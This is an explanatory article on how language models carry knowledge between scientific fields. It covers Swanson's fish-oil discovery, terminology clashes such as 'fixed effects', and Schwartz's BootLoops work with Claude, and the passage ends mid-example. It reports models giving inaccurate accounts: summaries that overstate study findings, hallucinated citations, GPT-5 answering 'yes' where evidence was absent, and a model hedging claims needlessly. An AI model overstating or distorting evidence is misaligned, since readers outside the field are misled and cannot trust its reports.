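# How language models carry knowledge between scientific disciplines, and why they make confident errors in unfamiliar fields

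## What does it take to carry knowledge from one discipline to another?

Knowledge transfer between disciplines is the use in one scientific field of a fact, idea or technique from another. The field that supplies the knowledge is the source field, and the one that takes it up is the target field. Transfer happens less often than it could, because each field has its own journals, vocabulary and methods, and few researchers follow more than one or two fields. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text from nearly all fields. Mammides and Papadopoulos (2024), in *The role of large language models in interdisciplinary research*, argue that these models can make it easier to move knowledge between fields, for example by helping ecologists adopt techniques that are common elsewhere. They also warn that the models can generate inaccurate information, which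 can lead researchers to false conclusions.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's phenomenon

People were looking for unused connections between fields long before language models existed. In 1986 Don Swanson of the University of Chicago proposed that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's phenomenon, a condition in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers contract and the skin turn white. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* notes that Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician. All his evidence came from articles other people had published.

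*EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, describes Swanson's steps. He began with articles on Raynaud's, a few of which reported that patients had unusually viscous blood and red cells that deformed less easily than normal. He then searched the literature on blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil lowers viscosity and makes red cells more deformable. If fish oil is A, the state of the blood is B, and Raynaud's is C, one set of articles linked A to B and another linked B to C, but nobody had linked A to C in print.

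In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) set two conditions for this kind of discovery. The two literatures must be complementary, meaning that an argument begun in one continues in the other. They must also be noninteractive, which means that neither cites the other and other articles do not cite them together. Noninteraction makes the link likely to be new to the printed record, though a clinician may well have had the same thought and never written it down.

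The chain does not prove that A affects C. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing it. In either case, both links would hold but the conclusion would be false. Swanson and Smalheiser meant the method only to point out an association worth investigating.

In 1988, eleven indirect connections between magnesium and migraine led Swanson to suggest that a lack of magnesium plays a part in migraine. By 1996, more than 12 research groups had reported either that migraine patients were deficient in magnesium or that they responded well to supplements. In a later case, indirect links pointed to a possible harm. Clinical evidence suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but the links gave reason to fear that it could make patients' cognitive problems worse.

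By then Swanson and Smalheiser had written software, ARROWSMITH, to help with the search. It took the titles of two sets of articles from MEDLINE, which then held 8 million medical records, removed about 5,000 uninformative words, and listed the words that both sets shared. A person who knew the subject still had to decide which shared words were meaningful, and this step proved hard to automate. In 2004 *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked possible partners for Raynaud's by the number of intermediate terms they had in common with it, and fish oil came 1,025th. According to the same paper, Swanson did not work outward from the disease in this case, contrary to the usual account. If that is right, he had fish oil in mind early on and did not have to pick it out from a thousand other candidates.

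A clinical trial soon seemed to support the hypothesis. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College gave 32 patients 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil and measured how their fingers responded to cold. They published the full results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form with no underlying disease, benefited. Among those patients, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, presented the first report of this trial as support for his method.

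That was a lot to base on 32 patients, and later evidence has added little. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009), a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, three of them on essential fatty acids, found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement and rated most of the trials as negative, old and of poor quality. A 2025 review, *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, still cites the Albany trial on fish oil and calls for more rigorous studies of natural remedies. The standard first drug is a calcium channel blocker such as nifedipine. Almost forty years on, nobody has settled whether fish oil helps. Swanson did show that an outsider could find a connection that was missing from the literature and worth testing in a trial.

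### Vocabulary gaps and method gaps

Two fields have a vocabulary gap when they use one word for different things, or different words for one thing. Astronomers call every element heavier than helium a metal, so they count oxygen as a metal, which chemists do not. Even a single specialty can have several words for one thing. Belch, Carlizza and colleagues (2017), in *ESVM guidelines*, found that medical authors chose between Raynaud's "disease", "syndrome" and "phenomenon" more or less arbitrarily, and recommended using only "phenomenon". Between fields that share no journals or conferences, nobody is in a position to make such a recommendation. A program that matches words in titles, as ARROWSMITH did, will miss a link whenever the two literatures have different names for B.

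A method gap exists when people in one field have a problem that a technique known only in another field would solve. The physicist Allan Cormack, who shared the 1979 Nobel Prize in medicine for his part in developing the CT scanner, faced such a gap for years. An X-ray beam crossing the body gives only the total absorption along its path. To draw a cross-section, one must calculate the absorption f at every point from the totals g(L) = ∫ f ds along many lines L. Johann Radon had solved this as a problem in pure mathematics in 1917. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Cormack did not know of Radon's solution when he started in 1956, so he worked out his own.

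Cormack (1979), in *Early Two-dimensional Reconstruction*, recalled that he heard of Radon's work only in the early 1970s. At about the same time he learned that Harald Cramér and Herman Wold had solved the problem in statistics in 1936, and that Ronald Bracewell had reached a solution of the same form in radio astronomy. Cormack's own publication had met with almost no response. The most interesting request for a copy came from a Swiss avalanche research centre, since the method would also have worked for snow on mountains if someone could have put a detector under it. Cormack was able to do the mathematics himself, so not knowing about the earlier work led only to some duplicated effort, but it would have stopped a researcher who lacked that ability.

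### Why researchers seldom cross fields

Swanson and Smalheiser traced the problem to the way science grows. Nobody can read everything, so researchers divide into specialties, and when a specialty gets too big to follow, it splits. This keeps each person's reading manageable, but the number of possible links between specialties grows much faster than the number of specialties. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n specialties, so 10 specialties make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Most pairs have no useful connection, but somebody has to look to find out. Specialists, however, are trained within one specialty and find most of their readers there.

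Looking for knowledge in another field is difficult too. Hardy and Nicholl, in *Why interdisciplinary science is needed more than ever*, compare a scientist in a new field to a mixed martial arts fighter who takes up boxing and often struggles against professionals, even though the skills seem to carry over. They add that newcomers find it hard to understand a field fully but are tempted to believe they do. Moving into a new field can also hurt a scientist's career, because established experts there commonly object to grant proposals and papers from outsiders, and those experts are often the people best placed to judge the work.

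A method may cross between disciplines because the right two people work near each other. Hardy and Nicholl describe a case at Queen's University Belfast, where Yicong Li, a food scientist, was training a program to classify tea. The data had many samples of some kinds and few of others, so Li was generating synthetic samples to even out the numbers. In the physics department, Nicholl and a doctoral student, Xinyue Sheng, had the same imbalance in their data on cosmic explosions. They used synthetic samples too, along with a weighted loss function, which counts errors on each class in inverse proportion to its number of examples. With 1,000 examples of one class and 10 of another, a mistake on the rare class counts a hundred times as much. The weighting substantially improved the astrophysics results, and it is not specific to astrophysics. Hardy and Nicholl report no results for tea yet,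 so the method is still unproven there. The exchange happened because the university had been pushing its researchers to share their ways of analysing data.

### How a language model learns

A language model learns from text rather than from nearby colleagues. It is a very large mathematical function that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, developers run real text through the function and keep adjusting the parameters so that the word that came next gets a higher probability. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word, so the penalty is about 1.6 when p is 0.2 and about 0.2 when p is 0.8. In post-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions, please users or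 solve problems, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing a text.

A model lowers its pretraining penalty by predicting the sentences in its training data, whether or not they are correct. Models still learn many true things, because text on a well-studied subject tends to repeat the same facts in different wordings, while errors are more scattered. A dense field, which has a lot of text in the training data, offers much more of this repetition than a sparse field, which has little. How much text a field has depends partly on how many people work in it, and partly on whether they publish in English, put their work online where developers can collect it, and write down what they know at all. Laboratory know-how, for example, often passes from person to person without being written down.

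Training text can also be sparse on the connection between two fields that it covers well. In 1985 there was plenty of text on fish oil and plenty on Raynaud's, but apparently nothing on the two together. A model trained on all of it would have had good material on each topic but would have had to infer the connection. A model has to do this for any new connection between fields, because a connection already made in the text would not be new.

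### Hallucination, calibration and abstention

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a model, such as a citation to an article that does not exist. Hallucinations are partly statistical, because no general pattern lets a model work out an arbitrary fact that appeared once or never in its training text. Swanson could show a sceptic the articles behind each link in his A–B–C chains, but a model working closed-book, from what it learned in training and without search or documents, can make up the middle link and the text will read just as well. Retrieval, which means giving the model documents found by search to answer from, at least lets the reader check the answer against those documents.

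A confident error is a wrong answer that a model gives with high stated confidence or no sign of doubt. It does more harm than an error that comes with a warning. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy over many answers. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. If only 60% are right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration is different from knowledge, so even a perfectly calibrated model may not be very useful. An example is a model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence.

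An average can also hide the errors that matter for work between fields. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, all at 80% confidence. It gets 680 of 800 right in dense fields (85%) and 120 of 200 right in sparse ones (60%). The total is 800 out of 1,000, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, even though its accuracy in the sparse fields is 20 percentage points below its stated confidence. A tester has to score the fields separately to see this.

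A model can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying "I don't know". This prevents an error only when the model would otherwise have answered wrongly. A model that never abstains will eventually make something up, while one that abstains on everything unfamiliar will make few mistakes but never suggest an idea like fish oil for Raynaud's.

The user's own knowledge is the other safeguard. A rheumatologist has a fair chance of noticing an invented trial or a misused term in a model's answer about Raynaud's, but much less chance of noticing such errors in an answer about the physics of blood flow. Hardy and Nicholl make the general point that people who don't know a field cannot always tell whether a language model's answers about it are reliable. The breadth that lets a model connect distant fields therefore also leads it into fields where it, and often its user, can't easily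 detect errors.

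## Can a model translate between the vocabularies of two fields?

To carry knowledge between fields, a language model has to interpret each technical term as the source field does, then find words that people in the target field will understand correctly. Terms that only one field uses cause little confusion, but ordinary words that several fields use for different things are harder to translate, because a reader can have the wrong sense in mind and still find the text clear.

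### How a model settles on a sense

A model turns every word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers. The list for "bias" starts out the same in every text. As the list passes through the model's layers, a mechanism called attention adds information from other words in the text. The list comes to resemble those for other electrical terms when "bias" appears near "diode" and "voltage", and those for statistical terms when it appears near "sample" and "estimate". The words the model produces next depend on this adjusted list.

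How often each meaning of a term appeared in the training text also matters. Suppose 95% of a term's uses had a common meaning and 5% had a rare one, and a user's question contains a clue that is ten times as likely to appear with the rare meaning as with the common one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the rare meaning are (5/95) × 10, or about 0.53 to 1. That is a probability of 34%, so the common meaning is still more likely. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability to 84%. No model does exactly this calculation, but training to predict text rewards guesses that come close to it. A short question with few clues is therefore risky when the user means the term as used in a field with little training text.

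Models can also confuse words that look the same in two languages but have different meanings, such as "Angel", which is German for a fishing rod. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) reports that models tested on such false friends often chose the meaning from the language with more training text. It also describes a 2023 study in which very large models usually picked the right sense of ambiguous English words. Disciplines may be harder to tell apart than languages, though, because a German sentence is full of German words, while a statistical question from an economist can look almost the same as one from a medical researcher.

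### "Fixed effects" in economics and in medicine

Economists and medical researchers both use the term "fixed effects" when they analyse repeated measurements of the same units, such as hospitals, firms or patients. In econometrics, the term means a separate intercept for each unit. In biostatistics, it means the coefficients that apply to the whole population, as opposed to random effects, which vary from unit to unit.

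Imagine an economist who has five years of data on 200 hospitals and asks a language model whether more nurses reduce infections, "using fixed effects". In these invented data, hospitals with sicker patients employ more nurses and also have more infections. When a hospital adds one nurse per ward, its infections fall by 1 per 1,000 patients. When one compares different hospitals, however, each extra nurse per ward goes with 2 more infections per 1,000. The economist has this equation in mind:

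y_it = α_i + βx_it + ε_it

Here y is the infection rate of hospital i in year t, x is its staffing, and ε is noise. The intercept α_i absorbs everything about the hospital that stays the same over the five years, including how sick its patients usually are. The estimate of β then comes only from changes within hospitals, so it is −1.

A language model that takes the phrase in its biostatistical sense may fit a different equation:

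y_it = β₀ + βx_it + u_i + ε_it

Now β₀ and β are the fixed effects, and u_i is a random intercept for each hospital. The usual version of this equation assumes that u_i is unrelated to staffing, which is false here. The estimate of β becomes a weighted average of the two comparisons, w(−1) + (1 − w)(2). The weight w is small when staffing barely changes over time and the yearly infection figures are noisy. If w is 0.5, the estimate is +0.5, and the economist would wrongly conclude that extra nurses cause infections. The write-up could report "a fixed effect of 0.5" and add that the analysis accounts for differences between hospitals. A biostatistician would find that wording normal, but the economist would probably think "fixed effect" referred to the α_i.

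The opposite mix-up is easier to notice. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked laypeople, scientists and two chatbots to rate scientific claims. They included expertise as a fixed effect, in the biostatistical sense, and a random intercept for each participant. Someone who repeated the analysis with econometric fixed effects would give every participant a separate intercept. Nobody changed from layperson to scientist during the survey, so those intercepts would absorb the whole difference between the groups. Statistical software would typically drop the expertise variable, so the user would see that something had gone wrong.

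How often current models make either mistake is unknown. A user can avoid both by writing out the equation or asking for "a separate intercept for each hospital".

### Measuring field-specific words and senses

To find out how common such terms are, Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, analysed 12 million English abstracts from 2000 to 2019, covering 293 subfields. They scored how strongly each word t belongs to a subfield f with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

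score = ln[P(t | f) / P(t)] / −ln P(t, f)

P(t | f) is how often the word appears in the subfield, P(t) is how often it appears in all the abstracts and a large sample of Wikipedia, and P(t, f) is the probability that the word and the subfield occur together. A score of 1 means the word and subfield always occur together, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they never occur together.

This catches words such as "nanocomposite" but misses ordinary words with special senses. To separate the senses, Lucy and colleagues used a language model trained on scholarly text to generate five substitutes for each occurrence of about 4,400 common words. They grouped substitutes that tended to appear together into one sense. For "root", the substitutes included "crown" and "tooth" in dentistry but "plant" and "tree" in horticulture. For "bias", the top substitute was "skew" in statistics, "charge"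 in optoelectronics, "preference" in cognitive psychology and "error" in climatology. They then scored each sense with the same formula. In monetary economics, "liquid" scores an unremarkable 0.002 as a word, but its special sense (easy to turn into cash) scores 0.196.

Biology stood out for its distinctive words, while mathematics, technology, physics and economics more often used common words in special senses. Across subfields, the two practices were not significantly correlated. An outsider will see at once that "treg" (a regulatory T cell) in an immunology abstract needs looking up, but may not notice when a common word such as "liquid" has a special sense.

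In all 19 broad fields, articles with more field-specific words drew citations from a less diverse set of subfields. In 13 of those fields, the same was true of articles with more field-specific word senses. These are correlations, and articles on narrow topics may both need more jargon and interest fewer outsiders. The method also scores only single words, so it could detect a phrase like "fixed effects" only indirectly.

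Historians and philosophers of science have since started to use related measures. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) describes a score based on the lists of numbers a model produces, one for each occurrence of a term. The score is the average similarity between these lists. A high score suggests standardised usage. A low score can mean that the term has several senses, but it can also result from differences in topic, grammar or genre, so a person still has to read the examples.

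### Tests of models on technical terms

These measures describe how researchers write. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested whether models understand jargon, using notes from patients' health records. The models had to choose a term's definition from five similar ones and, in a separate task, decide whether a term was jargon in its context. Keng and Sun compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model released in 2024, with a version that other researchers had trained further on medical text.

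The general model chose the right definition 76.1% of the time and the medical version 74.1%, where guessing would give 20%. Both did badly at spotting jargon, scoring 58.8% and 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%. When the two disagreed on this task, the general model's mistakes were nearly all missed jargon, sometimes everyday words with a clinical sense, such as "tears" in a muscle. The medical version instead labelled almost everything in a clinical note as jargon. So extra training on a field's text did not teach this model to tell the field's special senses of words from ordinary ones.

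Some of these mistakes may come from the test itself. The non-jargon terms came from a list of terms that experts had marked as hard for lay readers. Keng and Sun reclassified them as non-jargon because their medical definitions resembled everyday ones, so a model that called one of them jargon was arguably not far wrong.

Larger models seem to do better. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* tested models on research into microbes that may cause cancer. The small models GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes misunderstood the field's methodological terms, which led GPT-5 Nano to rate some papers' evidence too low. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the language well enough for the task. Keng and Sun also built a jargon-spotting task from materials science abstracts, but neither study tested whether models could distinguish a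 term's meanings in different disciplines. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would give the strongest models the same term in questions from many disciplines, with few clues to its meaning, and count how often they chose the wrong one.

### Finding another field's words

A researcher who doesn't know a field's terms can't search its literature properly. *DiscipLink* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a search tool for this problem, built on GPT-4. The user describes a project, and GPT-4 lists disciplines that may be relevant. The tool then instructs GPT-4 to act as an expert in each discipline and give its advice as questions. For a project on older adults and misinformation, a question from psychology might be which cognitive strategies reduce belief in false information.

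When the user selects a question, GPT-4 writes several possible answers and lists the technical terms that go with each. The tool uses those terms to search Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and groups the results by theme. In Zheng and colleagues' example, this leads a computer scientist to "psychological inoculation", a term she had never met. GPT-4's answers may be wrong, but they can still contain the right vocabulary, and the user reads real papers instead of these answers. An earlier version of the tool suggested research topics as statements, which often contained hallucinations, so Zheng and colleagues switched to questions.

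The expert role affected which field GPT-4's questions came from. Without it, the questions about a project on using AI to help older people learn science were mostly about AI, but with it, GPT-4 produced an education research question about what motivates older learners. This fits the point about common senses, since an instruction to act as an education expert is one more clue that the user wants a less common reading.

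Zheng and colleagues tested DiscipLink on 12 postgraduate students. Each student spent 30 minutes surveying the literature on one interdisciplinary topic with DiscipLink and 30 minutes on another with their usual tools, mainly Google Scholar. Two experts scored the students' outlines out of 10 without knowing which tools the students had used. The DiscipLink outlines scored higher for helpfulness (6.67 against 6.04) and coverage of the subject (6.63 against 5.83). The students also reported less effort and more learning with DiscipLink. But they did not find significantly more topics or papers with it, and the experts did not rate the topics as more relevant or better supported.

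The tool seems to have helped people look more widely, though the gains were modest and the trial was small. The students knew which tool they were using, which may have affected their ratings. Both experts came from human–computer interaction, so they may not have been the best judges of whether an outline fairly represented other fields, such as education research.

In a second study, seven experienced researchers tried DiscipLink on their own projects. One with a background in chemistry and physics complained that its questions all began with "how" or "what" and never "why". Others disagreed about how closely the questions should stick to their projects. One wanted questions that went deep into psychology, because she had learned that she could not find out from second-hand accounts why psychologists had chosen a particular model.

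Mammides, a conservation scientist, and Papadopoulos, a machine learning expert, used chatbots more informally while working together on monitoring birds with sound recorders. Each had language models give them "crash courses" in the other's subject, using terms they already knew. They could ask as many questions as they liked without taking up the other's time. Their account is encouraging, but they did not measure how accurate the lessons were. They also had an unusual advantage, since each could check doubtful explanations with the other.

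### When a summary drops the qualifications

A translation can get every term right and still overstate a finding. One clinical trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarised it as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26 weeks. A diabetes specialist might fill these in from experience, but a reader from another field probably couldn't.

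The example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, and checked whether the conclusions were broader than in the originals. They looked for three changes: a claim about a specific or quantified group became a claim about a whole category, the past tense became the present, or a finding became a recommendation. Some summaries came from a plain request, and others from a prompt telling the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

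On 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion, the results were as follows.

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, plain request | With a request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
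| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common in the summaries from every model that Peters and Chin-Yee tried it on except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They don't know why. Across all the abstracts, summaries from six of the ten models contained broad conclusions significantly more often than the originals did. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that medical experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

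Many of these changes are small. When a study found that coffee "did not" significantly increase extra heartbeats and the summary says that it "does not", few readers will be harmed. The percentages count changes of scope, so they don't measure how often summaries contain dangerous errors.

Peters and Chin-Yee also used the original text as their standard, but that text may claim too much. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. A model that can read only the abstract may therefore overstate the result even when its summary is faithful.

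Readers can add to the problem. Peters and colleagues surveyed 432 people about unqualified claims such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople thought the claims applied more broadly than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them as broader still. A scientist may write such a sentence with particular patients in mind, but an outsider or a model may read it as applying to nearly everyone.

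Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models from late 2026. The closest evidence is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measured changes in how certain a finding sounds. Models rewrote single-sentence findings as newspaper reports, and another model judged which version sounded more certain.

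GPT-5.4 made 15% of the findings sound more certain and 31% less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 made 32% sound more certain and 24% less, and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 50% sound more certain and 20% less. Newer models therefore still change the strength of claims, but not all of them overstate more often than they understate. The human annotators who checked the judging model agreed only weakly with one another, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. In a further test on five mostly smaller models, telling the models to preserve certainty made overstatement and understatement about equally common, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed the strength of the claim.

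GPT-5 has also overstated medical evidence when answering questions. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, one question was whether a shoulder operation helps people with muscular dystrophy use their arms. GPT-5 noted that there were no randomised trials but answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". In other cases it confused "no evidence" with "no", which in medicine means that researchers have looked for a benefit and found none.

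The newest GPT models can also err in the opposite direction, by qualifying claims too heavily. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), Liao, Huang and colleagues asked models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%. Two doctoral students checked its changes against the full papers and found that most of the retractions were justified, but most of the added qualifications were of no use to a careful reader. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, the extra qualifications disappeared. They did not test summaries, so GPT-6-astra may still overstate findings when a user asks for a short, simple account.

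## Can a model carry a method from one field into another?

Closing a method gap takes several steps. Someone has to notice that a problem in the target field has the same structure as one another field has solved, recall the method, and adapt it to the new data and assumptions. Then they have to run the method, check the result, and find out whether anyone in the target field cares about the answer. Allan Cormack, for example, had the skill to adapt and run Radon's method but did not know of it.

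A language model may do some of these steps well and others badly. A user who asks a model to apply survival analysis to sunspots has already noticed the connection, so a good answer shows only that the model can do the later steps. Judging each case therefore requires knowing which steps the model did and which the user did.

### Does knowing two fields mean connecting them?

Models have read about most methods and most problems, but they do not necessarily connect the two. Two experiments from 2024 tested whether models could do a much simpler task, combining facts they had learned separately.

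Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. One document might name a fictional person's spouse, and another the city where that spouse was born. The researchers then asked the models where the first person's spouse was born. The models could answer when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They could answer immediately if the two facts had appeared together in one training document or in the prompt, so the difficulty was in combining facts learned separately.

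Written reasoning helps because it splits the problem in two. The model first writes the spouse's name, then predicts the city from text that includes that name. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a 2025 revision of the paper, found that models could answer without written reasoning when one of the two facts was invented and the other was real. The failure was therefore less general than the original title suggested.

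In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues found that models could sometimes combine scattered information without writing out their reasoning. They trained a model on the distances between known cities and one city identified only by a code. The model could then identify the coded city as Paris, although this was not stated in any training document. Other models trained on single coin tosses could determine whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

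These models are now old, and current ones usually reason at length before they answer, so the limit that Balesni, Korbak and Evans found matters less than it did. But they asked where a person's spouse was born, which already specifies the two facts to combine. Don Swanson had no such question when he connected fish oil to Raynaud's phenomenon.

Models may also look for connections in the wrong places. *The Alien Space of Science* (Rahaman, 2026) reports that models asked for new research ideas tend to recombine parts of the literature that are already dense. Rahaman broke 16,068 papers on language models into small conceptual units. One model then scored how workable a combination of units would be as a project, and another scored how likely any existing group of researchers was to think of it.

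Choosing workable but unlikely combinations produced a more varied set of ideas than asking frontier models directly, even when those models were given all their earlier suggestions. All the papers came from machine learning and language processing, so this did not test transfer between disciplines. It does suggest that a model's first ideas will often be connections that people in the field would have made anyway.

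### From particle collisions to family trees

Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard University, spent the summer of 2026 looking for connections between fields with Claude, Anthropic's language model. He had already supervised Claude through a long physics calculation, described in *Vibe physics* (2026), and this time he looked for problems that suited the model's strengths. He thought researchers in many fields were stuck on problems that mathematicians, physicists or computer scientists had solved long ago. *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) presents the toolkit of programs that came out of this work.

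The toolkit began with Feynman integrals. Particle physicists predict what happens in a collision by drawing diagrams of the ways the particles could interact. Each diagram stands for an integral, and solving one of the hardest can be enough for a doctoral thesis. According to DeepTech's Chinese news report *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), Schwartz knew that these integrals also turned up in cosmology and string theory, but Claude pointed out that many of them have the same form as the evidence integrals of Bayesian statistics, which biologists use to compare hypotheses.

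The evidence for a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the data, averaged over all the values that its unknown quantities might have. Schwartz's example is a coin that lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses. If the coin is fair, the observed sequence has a probability of 1/1024. If the coin has an unknown probability of heads x, and every x from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the evidence is

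∫₀¹ x⁸(1 − x)² dx = 8! × 2! / 11! = 1/495

The data are about 2.1 times as probable with an unknown bias as with a fair coin, which is weak evidence for a bias.

Now take the simplest Feynman diagram that contains a loop, in which two massless particles travel between the same two points. Physicists raise each particle's factor in the integral to a power, here a and b, and they treat the number of dimensions d as adjustable. Apart from a factor in front, the integral is

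∫₀¹ x^(d/2 − b − 1) (1 − x)^(d/2 − a − 1) dx

This is the coin integral with different exponents. More complicated cases also match, because both fields integrate polynomials raised to powers. In statistics, each polynomial is the probability of an outcome, and its exponent is the number of times that outcome occurred. In physics, the polynomials come from the shape of the diagram, and the exponents depend on a, b and d.

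The match is useful because physicists seldom work out such integrals one at a time. They use integration by parts to find equations that link integrals whose exponents differ by whole numbers. After solving a few of the integrals, they can get the rest by arithmetic. The coin shows how this works. Let Z(h, t) be the evidence for h heads and t tails. The function x^(h+1)(1 − x)^(t+1) is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so its derivative integrates to zero, which gives

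(h + 1) Z(h, t + 1) = (t + 1) Z(h + 1, t)

Since x and 1 − x add up to 1, it is also true that Z(h + 1, t) + Z(h, t + 1) = Z(h, t). Combining the two equations gives

Z(h + 1, t) = Z(h, t) × (h + 1)/(h + t + 2)

With no tosses, Z is 1. One head makes it 1/2, and a second head makes it 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The matching rule for tails then gives 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 for two heads and a tail. Only the first step needs an integral. Statisticians have long known this rule for coins. But harder problems have equations with many more terms, and physicists have spent decades writing programs to find and solve them.

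Biologists need such integrals to work out how species are related. In the Jukes–Cantor model, the simplest model of how DNA changes, every substitution of one base for another is equally likely. Suppose a branch of length t separates two species, and let x = e^(−4t/3), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the branch gets longer. A position in the DNA has the same base at both ends of the branch with probability (1 + 3x)/4, and it has any particular other base at the far end with probability (1 − x)/4. With a suitable prior on t, every x is equally likely. If the two species match at two positions and differ at a third, the probability of the second species' bases, given the first's, is

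∫₀¹ [(1 + 3x)/4]² [(1 − x)/4] dx = (1/64) ∫₀¹ (1 + 5x + 3x² − 9x³) dx = 9/256

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only powers of x, each of which integrates to a simple fraction, so the answer is an exact fraction too.

Comparing family trees requires at least four species. Four species can form three different trees, ignoring where the root lies. Each tree has five branches, so each integral has five variables. BootLoops calculates the answer's remainders after division by many prime numbers and reconstructs the exact fraction from them. It then repeats the calculation with different primes to check whether it gets the same fraction.

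For thirty years, biologists have estimated these integrals with Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling and give error bars that are themselves estimates. An exact calculation has no sampling error and can prove that two trees have precisely equal evidence, which sampling cannot do.

The exact method has been practical only for four or five species under simple models of DNA change. The computation it needs grows steeply as species are added, and biologists often want to compare dozens. The fraction is also only as accurate as the biological model behind it, and in real DNA some substitutions occur more often than others.

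The connection wasn't entirely new either, since algebraic statisticians had already written such models in polynomial form and computed small cases exactly. Schwartz acknowledges this and doesn't claim any single part of the approach as his own. BootLoops added the physicists' tools. One program, Annihilator, finds the equations that a family of integrals satisfies. Claude wrote it for Feynman diagrams, and it worked on evolutionary trees without any changes.

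### Why programs compute every number

Claude plans each calculation, chooses the programs, runs them and reads their output. If no existing program does what is needed, Claude writes one. It wrote about a hundred for the Feynman integrals alone. According to Schwartz, Claude does none of the arithmetic or algebra itself.

A language model generates likely text, and a wrong digit in the middle of a long number looks as likely as the right one. That one error could make the rest of the calculation wrong. A program carries out the same operations every time, and anyone can rerun it.

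This arrangement replaces the risk of errors in the model's arithmetic with the risk of bugs in its code. For Feynman integrals, Schwartz therefore requires Claude's proposed formula to agree to at least 30 digits with a separate numerical calculation of the same integral, at points not used to derive the formula. A wrong formula would pass by chance about once in 10³⁰ tries. By October 2026, 30 formulas had passed. Fifteen matched published results, and Schwartz could find no earlier solution for the other fifteen. The test provides extremely strong numerical evidence, but not a symbolic proof.

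Ordinary programs can also produce wrong numbers without any warning. Schwartz's example is this sequence, which starts with x₀ = 2 and x₁ = −4:

x₍ₙ₊₁₎ = 111 − 1130/xₙ + 3000/(xₙ xₙ₋₁)

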